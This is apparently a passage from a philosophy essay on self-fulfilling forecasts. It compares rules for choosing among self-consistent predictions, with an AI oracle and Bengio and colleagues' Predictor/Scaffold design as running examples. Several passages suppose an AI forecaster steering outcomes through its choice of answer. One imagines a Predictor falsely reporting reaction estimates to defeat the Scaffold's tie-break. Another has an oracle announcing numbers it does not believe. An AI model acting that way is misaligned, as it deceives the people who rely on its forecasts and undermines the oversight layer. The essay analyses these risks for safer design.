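A set may also be as arbitrary as the number it replaces. Carr (2019) argues that imprecise credences face the same worries about arbitrariness that were meant to motivate them, and proposes that we instead be uncertain about what to believe. Heitzig can reply that a rule determines the end points of the set. This reply is weaker if the people who write the rule still have a lot to decide.

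### What the designers still choose

Heitzig says that the least set has no parameters apart from the family of sets from which the oracle may choose. Allowing any closed set gives the startup a forecast with gaps, while allowing only intervals gives [0.1, 0.4]. Designers must also choose a precision if they want the calculation to finish. With end points to two decimal places, there are 5,151 possible intervals, and the process stops after finitely many steps. Rounding outwards ensures that the forecast is never more precise than the exact answer would justify.

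The baseline is a fact about the world once we have specified what it means to give no forecast. But investors who hear that the oracle refused to answer might react differently from investors who never heard of the question, so the two cases could have different baselines. If the interval theorem's conditions hold, even a small difference can greatly change the answer, from [0.1, 0.79] at a baseline of 0.79 to [0.81, 0.9] at a baseline of 0.81. An oracle that could influence how people interpret its refusals could therefore influence its answers.

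Someone also has to choose between the least set and the even-handed one, and Heitzig leaves open which is better. There is also a greatest strongly self-consistent set. Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025) study similar operations on sets of probabilities in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*. They reach the least and greatest fixed points by starting from the two ends of a range of sets. For processes that steadily bring different probability distributions closer together, they prove there is only one fixed set, whatever the starting point. A case with several self-consistent forecasts, like the startup, lacks this convergence, so someone still has to choose a set.

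Finally, the rule needs predictions of how people would react to sets that the oracle never announces. The oracle sees only what follows its actual announcement, so it can't check these predictions directly. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. A mistake about one unannounced set could change which set the rule selects.

Designers have some influence over the result through these choices, but they make them before anyone asks a particular question. This limits the oracle's opportunity to favour one answer about the founder's startup, as Heitzig's safety argument requires. But fixing the rule in advance doesn't show that a rational person should believe the selected answer.

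### Ties that people can audit

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, keep a single forecast and require that people be able to inspect how a system chooses it. Their design, the Scientist AI, has two main parts. The *Predictor* estimates probabilities, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The *Scaffold* is code that selects which answers to release.

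Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, explain how such a system can handle forecasts that influence events. During training, its developers ask what the probability of an event would be if the system output q, for different values of q. For the startup, the one correct answer for each q is f(q), so the Predictor never has to choose among 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. That choice arises only when the Scaffold searches for a forecast q that equals f(q) and finds three.

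Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to make this choice by explicit criteria that people have audited. The acceptable criteria include:

- the Predictor's score on its training objective
- its calibration on a fixed set of data
- the size of the gap between q and f(q)
- results on a fixed set of tests
- the predicted probability of a harmful event, with a preference for the forecast that makes it lower

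Most of these can't settle the founder's case. The gap is zero for all three forecasts, and the same Predictor supplies all three, so its record on old data doesn't distinguish them. The probability of harm can settle the case once the designers have specified what counts as harm. If the harm is employees losing their jobs, the Scaffold should probably announce 0.9. If the harm is the startup successfully selling a dangerous product, the Scaffold should announce 0.1. Bengio and colleagues say that people must make this normative decision and that it is very difficult.

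The Scaffold may also withhold a forecast if releasing it would increase the odds of harm too much compared with giving no answer. Suppose the designers treat the startup's failure as the harm. Without a forecast, the odds of failure are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. A forecast of 0.1 raises them to 9, a sixfold increase, so a strict enough limit would block it. A forecast of 0.9 lowers them to 1/9.

If no forecast is self-consistent, the Scaffold can release one that makes the gap between q and f(q) approximately as small as possible. Reaber's example in which no credence comes closest to its chance doesn't prevent this, because the system stores probabilities with limited precision, so it has only finitely many forecasts to compare. His deeper complaint still applies, since the Scaffold would release a forecast known to differ from the chance.

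Heitzig proposes the least set as another criterion for the Scaffold, which the system can apply without judgement. But the Scaffold releases a single output, and the set usually contains many numbers. Heitzig also suggests using sets to estimate harm. The Scaffold could then compare the highest probability of harm in the set with its limit to decide whether to release the answer, withhold it or refer the decision to someone else.

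The two approaches can lead to very different forecasts. In the newspaper example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the self-consistent forecasts of a bank run are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose that the chance of a run is 0.7 if the newspaper prints no forecast, and that there is no overshoot. Heitzig's least interval is then [0.7, 0.9], and if the newspaper prints it, the chance of a run is at least 0.7. A Scaffold that prefers the forecast with the lowest probability of harm would print 0.1, which reduces the chance of a run to 0.1.

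## The view that the forecaster should pick the best outcome

A Scaffold that prints the bank-run forecast with the lowest probability of harm breaks a tie using only a preference against a run. Alex Mennen's *When wishful thinking works* (2018), a post on the Alignment Forum, applies the same idea to everything a person cares about. Mennen credits it to Scott Garrabrant. You first discard every credence that isn't a fixed point. Any remaining credence will be correct if you hold it, so you may as well hold the one with the highest *expected utility*, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

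Mennen's example is a placebo that works even on people who know it is a placebo, provided they expect it to work. Suppose patients have a 0.9 chance of recovery if their credence that they will recover is at least 1/2, and a 0.2 chance otherwise. The self-consistent credences are 0.2 and 0.9. A patient who holds either one is right about her chance of recovery, but she is much more likely to recover if she holds 0.9.

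If someone cares only about whether the event happens, their expected utility is linear in its probability, so the best fixed point is always the highest or the lowest. An oracle that wants the founder's startup to succeed will announce 0.9, one that sides with her competitor will announce 0.1, and neither will announce 0.8. Reaber gives similar advice to an influential blogger who likes candidate K and whose published estimate of K's vote share affects that share. If the blogger also wants to be honest, they should publish the highest fixed point, unless K would do even better if they said nothing.

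The rule ranks outcomes instead of numbers, so unlike a preference for the higher number, it gives the same answer whether we describe a case in terms of success or failure. If you don't care which outcome occurs, as with most truth-teller sentences, the rule permits every self-consistent credence.

### Why stop at the fixed points?

Someone who cares about outcomes might do better with a credence that isn't self-consistent. In Promotion, Alice's chance of getting the job would be 1 if her credence were 0, but it is only 1/2 at the one self-consistent credence. On this view, she should choose whichever credence m has the best result f(m).

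Mennen replies that nobody can choose a belief in this way. If you pick m to get the chance f(m), you are relying on that chance, so f(m) is what you really believe. The chance depends on your real belief, so it becomes f(f(m)). If Alice picks 0 because f(0) is 1, she now expects the promotion. Her boss notices, and her chance drops to f(1), which is 0.

The argument is less successful with the startup's reaction function. Suppose the founder's chance depends on her own private credence, and she picks 1 because f(1) is 0.95. By Mennen's reasoning she really believes 0.95, so the chance becomes f(0.95), or about 0.93. That is still better than the 0.9 she would get at the best fixed point. Repeating the step gives about 0.92, and further repetitions approach 0.9 without falling below it, whereas in Promotion they alternate between 0 and 1.

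So the f(f(m)) calculation doesn't show that leaving the fixed points never leads to a better outcome. The Principal Principle gives a better reason to stay with them. At 0.95 or 0.93, the founder still knows her credence differs from the chance, so she can't rationally keep it. At a fixed point, f(m) equals m, so the belief she relies on when choosing is the one she ends up with.

Mennen's reply also assumes that the outcome depends on the credence that guided the choice. Alice could hire a hypnotist to convince her that she has no chance of promotion and to make her forget the arrangement. She expects to be promoted when she hires him, but her credence is 0 when her boss sees her, and she gets the promotion. Her belief is false and irrational, though hiring the hypnotist may have been sensible.

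A public forecaster doesn't need a hypnotist, because it can announce a number it doesn't believe. An oracle can believe 0.95 and print 1. Investors react to the printed 1, which makes the chance 0.95, so the oracle's belief is accurate. For public forecasts we therefore need a separate rule against announcing what one doesn't believe, which is why Reaber stipulates that the blogger wants to be honest.

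For cases with no fixed point, Mennen fills in the jump with a vertical line, as reflective oracles do, and adds a small random error that the person can't detect. Annie's credence in the threshold liar is then very close to 1/2, but she doesn't know whether it is above or below. In the threshold truth-teller, filling the jump adds 1/2 as a candidate credence. Its expected utility is the average of the expected utilities at 0 and 1, so it is never higher than the better of the two.

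### Choosing an action by expecting it

Ordinary choice is a special case of the rule if people always act as they expect to. Let x be your credence that you will have tea instead of coffee. By assumption, x is also your chance of having tea, so the case has the same structure as Leap and every credence is self-consistent. If tea is worth 3 to you and coffee 2, the expected utility is 3x + 2(1 − x), or 2 + x. This is highest when x is 1, so you expect to have tea and you have it, just as if you had chosen the better drink. Velleman's epistemic freedom allows you to expect either drink, and the utility rule determines which one you should expect.

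Real people don't always act as they expect to. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, discusses the familiar example of Professor Procrastinate, who has strong reason to write a review but predicts that he won't. If he has a 10% chance of writing it whatever he believes, the only fixed point is 0.1, so the utility rule doesn't justify expecting success. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) finds a tension between viewing a choice as one's own to make and managing one's known weaknesses, which requires predicting one's own bad choices. The professor can use the reaction function to decide between these attitudes, choosing if his expectation would affect what he does and otherwise predicting. But he has to find out whether it would, and a procrastinator may judge this poorly.

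The rule also explains why someone might act at random. You would have no reason to randomize if only your action affected the result, but Mennen points out that other players who know your strategy will react to your probabilities. Suppose you play Matching Pennies, and your opponent wins if the coins differ. If the opponent knows your probability x of showing heads, you win with a probability equal to the smaller of x and 1 − x, so your best choice is x = 1/2.

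Mennen says that if one player picks the best fixed point and the other makes the best reply, they will reach the Nash equilibrium that the first player likes most. This is true for the two drivers, but not for every game. Suppose a potter can make a bowl well or badly, and a customer must decide whether to buy it before seeing it. The bowl sells for 3, and good clay costs the potter 1. The customer gains 1 from a good bowl and loses 1 on a bad one. Bad clay is cheaper whatever the customer does, so in the only equilibrium the potter makes a bad bowl, the customer doesn't buy it, and the potter earns nothing.

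Suppose the potter always acts as he expects to, and the customer knows what he expects. If he expects to make a good bowl, he makes one, the customer buys it, and he earns 2. His expectation is self-consistent, but the outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium, because he could earn 3 by switching to bad clay after the sale. The utility rule gives players the best result they could get by committing to a strategy in advance. That result is at least as good for them as any equilibrium, and sometimes better.

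The outcome is less clear when both players use the rule. Mennen expects them to reach an equilibrium in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse. For the drivers, this excludes tossing coins but leaves a tie between left and right. If they break the tie separately, one may choose left and the other right, and each will be wrong about the other. In a comment on Mennen's post, Stuart Armstrong asks whether the players share a source of randomness. A coin that both drivers can see would let them agree on a side.

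### Does the king's adviser predict or decide?

In Reaber's King's Advisor case, the king of Mars executes each prisoner with a probability equal to the adviser's credence that the prisoner will be executed. The utility rule requires a credence of 0 if the adviser thinks the prisoner should live and 1 if he thinks the prisoner should die. A credence of 1/2 gives the prisoner an even chance of execution, and the rule permits it only if the adviser is indifferent between the two outcomes.

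Suppose a cautious new adviser reads that the king executed 90% of thieves under the previous adviser. He adopts a credence of 0.9 that each thief will be executed, and he is right, as about nine in ten are. A merciful adviser instead asks whether theft deserves death, concludes that it doesn't, and adopts a credence of 0. Every thief then goes free, so his credence is also correct.

Hieronymi distinguishes prediction from decision by the reasons people use. If you ask whether you *will* lose a match, you consider evidence, such as your opponent's skill, and anyone else could ask the same question about you. Only you can settle whether *to* lose it, and you do so by considering what would be good about losing. Both questions can lead you to the same view of your future. By this test, the cautious adviser is predicting and the merciful one is deciding, although the king's mind reader measures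 a credence in both.

Hieronymi's account offers a reply to the cautious adviser, who might say that he only followed the evidence. It separates what is *certain* from what is *impervious* to our decisions. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a fatal illness whatever they do. They should plan around that chance, even though the outcome is uncertain. A thief's fate isn't impervious to the adviser's decisions, because the 90% figure stays accurate only as long as advisers keep adopting it.

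Another of Hieronymi's examples shows how unusual the adviser's position is. Neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will walk. But this prediction isn't enough to make you walk intentionally, because you still have to decide to go, even if the chip causes that decision. The adviser can decide a prisoner's fate, but he doesn't have to decide anything to determine it, because the king acts on his credence however it arose.

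The adviser might both predict his choice and make it. Hieronymi describes someone who becomes confident that they will adopt a child because they trust their best friend, who is already confident of it. They haven't yet come to see the reasons for adopting or made the decision, but their confidence doesn't prevent them from deciding later. Similarly, an adviser who knows from long experience that he always spares debtors can still weigh the reasons for sparing this one. But if the adviser is already certain when the king measures his credence, the debtor is safe even if the adviser never weighs those reasons.

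The problem also arises in hospitals and courts. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) discusses coma patients who die after doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support because of that prediction. *Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen) describes defendants who go to prison after a high-risk rating and then reoffend mainly because of what prison did to them, so the rating was correct, but not for the reasons behind it.

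Suppose a coma patient would have a 30% chance of recovery with continued treatment, and the doctors stop treatment if they forecast a chance below 10%. Forecasts of 0% and 30% are then both self-consistent. Doctors who always forecast 0% would have a perfect record, and that record would not show that three in ten of their patients could have recovered. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* argues that self-fulfilling predictions have this fault apart from any harm they do, because they hide mistakes in how people make and use predictions and so make it hard to hold anyone to account. The utility rule would at least make the doctors compare the two forecasts, though they would still need to know what the patient would have wanted.

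### Is this just wishful thinking?

Under the utility rule, wishes matter only in choosing among credences that pass the fixed-point test, so the rule does not recommend wishful thinking, though it may seem to. If the chance of rain is 0.7 whatever people believe, only 0.7 passes, and wanting dry weather makes no difference.

William James held that there are cases "where faith in a fact can help create the fact". The Gifford lecture *Self-Verifying Beliefs* finds an earlier example in Vergil, who says of a crew in a boat race that "they can because they think they can". Their confidence may help them row faster, but not necessarily fast enough to win. If a rival crew is equally confident of winning, at least one of the crews is wrong.

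Wishes can also distort people's estimates of how much their beliefs matter. A patient who badly wants to recover may think that confidence will raise her chance to 0.9 when it is 0.2 whatever she believes. Her credence of 0.9 is then wishful thinking. If many patients made this mistake, their poor results would expose it. The opposite mistake is harder to correct. An oracle that wrongly assumes optimistic forecasts always backfire will announce 0.1, see about one startup in ten succeed, and never learn what would have happened after a forecast of 0.9.

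A more philosophical objection is that the rule relies on the wrong kind of reason. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, the money makes the belief useful but doesn't make it more likely to be true. Perhaps the patient's wish to get well is also the wrong kind of reason to expect recovery.

Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, tries to answer this objection. Antill shares the critics' scepticism about *pragmatic* reasons, which show something good about having a belief, but argues that *optimistic* reasons, which show something good about what we believe, can be genuine reasons for belief. Imagine a hungry child who will be fed only if she believes she will be, because her belief prompts a parent to feed her. She will be right whether she believes it or disbelieves it, so truth gives her no reason to prefer either, but her hunger gives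 her a reason to believe it. When the facts depend on our beliefs, Antill argues, we can determine what is true by deciding what is *to be* true, and the reasons for that decision can also be reasons for the belief.

Antill's view and Mennen's rule can disagree. Suppose the patient with the placebo values recovery at 100, so that credences of 0.2 and 0.9 are worth 20 and 90 to her. Someone then offers her a payment worth 80 if she holds the lower credence. That credence is now worth 100 in total, which is more than 90, so by Mennen's rule she should switch to 0.2. By Antill's standard the payment is irrelevant, because it doesn't show anything good about staying ill. We can bring the two closer by having Mennen's rule count only the value of the outcome that the credence is about.

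A critic can still use Hieronymi's distinction to argue that someone who settles what is to be true has made a decision, and that their belief about the future merely accompanies it. The rule would then be good advice about deciding, but would not explain what makes the belief rational. Antill's account would also have to be extended to cover the founder, because Antill calls a belief "self-fulfilling" only if it is enough to make itself true, and the founder's confidence of 0.9 leaves her a 10% chance of failure.

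### Whose preferences should count?

When a forecast is public, one party's preferences can determine what happens to everyone else. Suppose the founder's oracle and her competitor's oracle each make forecasts for 100 similar but unconnected startups. The founder's oracle announces a 0.9 chance of success each time and about 90 succeed, while the competitor's announces 0.1 and about 10 succeed. Both oracles are honest and have excellent records, so an auditor who checks only accuracy can't tell that either is favouring anyone. To detect this, the auditor would have to know the reaction function and work out which other forecasts would also have come true.

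This is the basis of Heitzig's worry about AI systems that choose among self-consistent answers. Any rule for choosing gives the system some discretion, and Heitzig calls the rule a lever that the system could learn to pull. On this view, the utility rule is the most worrying, because following it means steering the outcome.

One reply is that people can read a preference against harm if it is declared in advance, object to it before the system makes any forecasts, and check the forecasts against it, none of which they can do with a hidden preference. Bengio and colleagues accept choosing the safer of several self-consistent forecasts because the preference is explicit in the Scaffold's code, not hidden in the Predictor. This separation matters because a Predictor with its own preferences could defeat the Scaffold's tie-break. If it falsely reported that a forecast of 0.9 would give the startup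 a chance of only 0.5, the Scaffold would discard 0.9 as not self-consistent before comparing any outcomes.

A declared preference against one kind of harm also gives a system less to pursue than a full ranking of outcomes would. Bengio and colleagues say that defining harm well enough to withstand a system optimising against the definition would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human intentions. Their design relies less on the definition, because it affects only which answers the Scaffold releases, not what the Predictor learns. A poor definition can still lead the Scaffold to pick the wrong forecast.

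Declaring a preference also doesn't make it fair. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale on credit scores, which can cause the financial distress they are supposed to predict, because a bad score makes borrowing more expensive. Suppose that forecasts of 0.1 and 0.4 for a borrower's risk of default are both self-consistent. A lender that earns more from the higher interest rate could openly announce a policy of choosing 0.4. The borrower would know how the lender chose the forecast and would still have good reason to complain. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (2025) argues that predictions with such effects create new responsibilities for developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers.

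Even a preference that everyone shares can lead the forecaster to choose badly if it concerns the record of events instead of the events. When police send extra patrols to an area with a high crime forecast, the patrols record more crime, even if no more crimes take place. Suppose a city's forecaster must choose the self-consistent forecast with the least recorded crime. It will forecast little crime, the police will stay away, and recorded crime will be low, as forecast, however many crimes people commit.

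## How the rules fare on the same tests

The table compares the rules on three of the earlier cases. The accuracy rule uses the Brier score and is limited to fixed points. The truth-teller's baseline is 0.

| Rule | Threshold truth-teller | Leap | Startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any self-consistent credence | 0 or 1 | any number | 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 |
| Most accurate fixed point | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.1 or 0.9 |
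| Attracting fixed point | 0 or 1 | none | 0.1 or 0.9 |
| Repeated correction from the baseline | 0 | the baseline | 0.1 |
| Fixed point nearest 1/2 | 0 or 1 | 1/2 | 0.8 |
| Least credal set | {0} | {the baseline} | [0.1, 0.4], if only intervals count |
| Even-handed credal set | {0, 1} | [0, 1] | [0.1, 0.9] |
| Best outcome | the better one, or either if they are equally good | 1, if Bob wants to land safely | 0.9 for the founder, 0.1 for her competitor |

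No two rules agree on all three cases.

### Does the rule always name one answer?

Reaber suspects that rules for choosing among fixed points will always leave some cases undecided. In the table, the accuracy, stability and nearest-to-1/2 rules all do. The best-outcome rule does better, since it leaves a tie only when the person is indifferent between the results.

But a best fixed point may not exist. Reaber notes that if f is continuous, some fixed point is nearest to 1/2 and some fixed point is farthest from it, but if f has a jump, there may be no such points. Suppose Bob's chance of clearing the chasm equals his credence unless he is certain of success, in which case he gets careless and his chance is 1/2. Every credence except 1 is then self-consistent. If Bob wants to land safely, 0.99 is better than 0.9 and 0.999 is better still, so the best-outcome rule gives no answer. Under the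 accuracy rule, he should be certain he will fall.

An inexact mind reader would smooth out the jump. If Bob's chance starts to drop once his credence passes 0.99, then 0.99 is his best self-consistent credence, so the answer depends on exactly where the drop begins.

Measuring several credences at once causes another difficulty. Suppose a mind reader measures your credences in two claims, and the only self-consistent pairs are (0.5, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.7). Which pair is nearer to (0.5, 0.5) depends on how we measure distance. If we add the two differences, the first pair is nearer, at 0.3 compared with 0.4. If we use straight-line distance, the second is nearer, at about 0.28 compared with 0.3. Reaber doubts that any one way of measuring such distances has a special connection with rationality.

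The two credal-set rules always name one answer, though a bettor still needs a single number.

### Does it treat a claim and its negation alike?

If a rule selects p for a claim, it should select 1 − p for the claim's negation. The nearest-to-1/2 rule, the Brier score and the stability rule all meet this condition, because distances from 1/2 and slopes stay the same when we replace the claim with its negation. A preference for the higher number fails it, and so does a scoring rule that breaks the startup's tie by favouring high probabilities.

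For the threshold truth-teller, the condition rules out nearly every way of breaking the tie between 0 and 1. A rule that uses only f can break it only by relying on f's value at exactly 1/2.

We could select whatever value f takes at 1/2. This rule selects 1 for the sentence. The negation is true if the credence in it is *more than* 1/2, so the rule selects 0 for the negation, as the condition requires. But if we change "at least 1/2" to "more than 1/2" in the sentence, the rule selects 0. It is hard to believe that such a small change in wording could require a reasoner to switch from certainty that the sentence is true to certainty that it is false.

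Breaking the tie any other way requires something besides f, such as the baseline, the person's record or their wishes. Heitzig points out that the least set doesn't favour high or low probabilities, since swapping p and 1 − p throughout changes nothing. The least set for the truth-teller is still {0}, because the baseline is 0.

A game devised by the philosopher Andrew Reisner, described in the philosophy seminar handout *Do Self-Fulfilling Beliefs Refute Evidentialism?* (2017), shows how arbitrary such an outside fact can be. A computer reads a player's mind and a minute later shows a number on a screen. If she believes that a particular number n will appear, the computer shows n/2 + 1 when n is zero or positive, and n/2 − 1 when n is negative. If she has no such belief, it shows 16. A belief that n will appear comes true only when n is 2 or −2.

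Apart from what happens at 0, the computer treats positive and negative numbers alike, so only the default of 16 distinguishes 2 from −2. If a player starts by expecting 16 and keeps correcting her expectation, it moves to 9, 5.5 and 3.75, and approaches 2. If the default were −16, it would approach −2. But if she expects 2 or −2 from the start, the computer never shows the default, and it is unclear why the default should matter to her.

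### Can a tiny change reverse the verdict?

In the startup case, rules that start from the baseline give very different answers for baselines of 0.79 and 0.81. Few people could estimate a startup's prospects to within two percentage points, but that difference determines whether the startup will probably fail or probably succeed.

The accuracy rule ties 0.1 and 0.9 only because they are equally far from 1/2. If the upper fixed point moves to 0.91, its expected Brier penalty falls from 0.09 to about 0.082, and the rule requires 0.91. If it moves to 0.89, the penalty rises to about 0.098, and the rule requires 0.1. The rule can therefore change the founder's chance of success by about 0.8 for a gain of less than 0.01 in expected accuracy.

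These changes hardly affect the nearest-to-1/2 rule and the best-outcome rule, but both are sensitive to how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. Suppose the chance of success is a weighted average, with 98% of the weight on f(x) and 2% on the baseline of 0.4. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the curve was less than 0.005 above the diagonal, so this small change pulls it below and leaves only one self-consistent forecast, at about 0.11. The nearest-to-1/2 rule previously gave 0.8 and the best-outcome rule gave 0.9, but both now give 0.11. The founder would need a very precise estimate of her investors' reactions to rely on 0.9.

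Any rule that always selects a single self-consistent forecast must sometimes jump. When the startup's curve is 0.01 below its original position, only a forecast of about 0.08 is self-consistent. When it is 0.1 above, with chances capped at 1, only a forecast of 1 is. If the selected forecast moved smoothly from 0.08 to 1 as the curve gradually rose between these positions, it would pass 0.4 before it reached 0.85. But 0.85 is self-consistent only when the curve is about 0.005 below its original position, and 0.4 only when it is about 0.09 above. The rising curve reaches the position for 0.85 first, so the selected forecast must jump.

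One could avoid jumps by announcing every chance that any answer could bring about, an idea Heitzig considers and rejects. For the startup, this is the range from 0.05 to 0.95, and a small change in f moves its ends only slightly. But the founder learns almost nothing from so wide a range. The range also includes chances that no reading of it would produce. For example, her chance is 0.05 only after a forecast of 0, which is outside the range.

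### Does it fit with learning from experience?

Reaber's argument from experience would let people keep a credence that their record supports, whatever the official rule requires. He worried that a parallel argument would excuse a habit of holding credences that are not fixed points.

The two habits lead to different credences in the startup case. Suppose one person's credence was 0.8 in a hundred such cases. Before the next measurement, she should have a credence of about 0.8. Suppose another person's credence was always 0.5, which made the chance about 0.42 each time. He should have a credence of about 0.42.

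The parallel isn't exact. The chance is 0.8 if the first person keeps a credence of 0.8, but if the second keeps 0.42, he lowers the chance to about 0.33, and he can work this out in advance. So we could accept a narrower principle, that you may keep a credence your record supports *if it is self-consistent*. This principle doesn't entitle the second person to keep 0.42, but it still conflicts with any rule that forbids the first to keep 0.8.

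The view that any self-consistent credence will do avoids this conflict. Defenders of the other rules can answer that Professor Procrastinate's past failures are good evidence that he won't write the review, but no reason for him to put it off. This answer is most convincing for the best-outcome rule, which treats choosing a credence as a kind of decision. It is less convincing for the accuracy rule, whose defenders want credences to follow the evidence in ordinary cases.

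The conflict arises only for people who have broken the rule in the past. A forecasting program that has always applied the same rule has a record consistent with it.

### What the disagreements are about

Some of these disputes are about whether epistemic rationality, the kind concerned with truth and evidence, requires anything of a credence beyond self-consistency. Reaber doubts that it does. Reisner argues that the player in the numbers game has no evidence for 2 or for −2, since she has no evidence about which she will come to believe. He says she must still believe one of them, so some reasons for belief aren't evidence.

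*Do Self-Fulfilling Beliefs Refute Evidentialism?* raises several doubts about this argument. Once the player believes in 2, she has ordinary evidence for it, because she knows her belief will make the computer show 2, and she loses her supposed reason to believe in −2. Many philosophers also hold that a consideration can be a reason for a belief only if someone could hold the belief *for* that reason, and it is doubtful that the player could ever do so here.

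According to the handout, she also may not need to end up with a stable belief. Perhaps she should suspend judgement, then believe in 16 once she notices that she has done so, then in 9, and so on. Dropping the demand for a fixed point would remove the problem of selecting one. The argument from the Principal Principle is an objection to doing the same for credences, at least for someone who knows her credence when the mind reader measures it.

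People who think epistemic rationality requires a fixed point but doesn't choose among them should reconsider if a principle that explains our judgements in ordinary cases also favours one of the startup's forecasts. Accuracy seemed to be such a principle, but it requires Friedrich to be certain of a terrible day. The relabelling argument shows that f alone provides no basis for such a principle in the truth-teller case. It doesn't settle the startup case, because the startup's curve is not symmetric.

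People also disagree about whether a rule may use facts beyond the reaction function f. One reason to think it may not is that f already determines which credences will be correct. Suppose two people face Leap with the same f, but one has cleared nine of ten earlier chasms and the other has cleared one of ten. Would it be a mistake for the second person to adopt a credence of 0.9, or only surprising? A convincing argument that it would be a mistake would require us to let a rule consider a person's record. If it would only be surprising, the record helps us predict a person's credence but doesn't justify it.

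Those who rely on the baseline have a further problem, because the baseline could be either a refusal to answer or a question nobody asked, and the two may lead to different chances. Their case is stronger the more often both baselines lead to the same fixed point in real situations.

Finally, a rule may be meant for a believer or for the designer of a forecaster, who has options that a believer lacks. For example, the designer could build an oracle that reports the chance of success on the assumption that nobody ever sees its answer. Heitzig objects that the founder makes this assumption false by reading the answer, so the reported chance is for a situation the founder isn't in.

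For a designer, it can be enough that a rule is public, predictable and hard to manipulate, even if another rule would have been just as good. Experiments could show whether Heitzig's approach meets this standard. If trained systems learned to distort their estimates of f or of the baseline to get the forecasts they preferred, fixing the rule in advance would offer little protection. The argument for a mechanical rule would be stronger if the systems didn't do this and people who chose case by case often favoured their own interests.

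A believer needs a reason to hold a credence, and a reliable habit of following a rule can supply one. Someone who always chooses credence 1 for threshold truth-tellers can predict that she will do so again, which gives her the advance evidence that Velleman's critics demand that the next one will be true. But someone who always chooses credence 0 has equally good evidence that the next one will be false.
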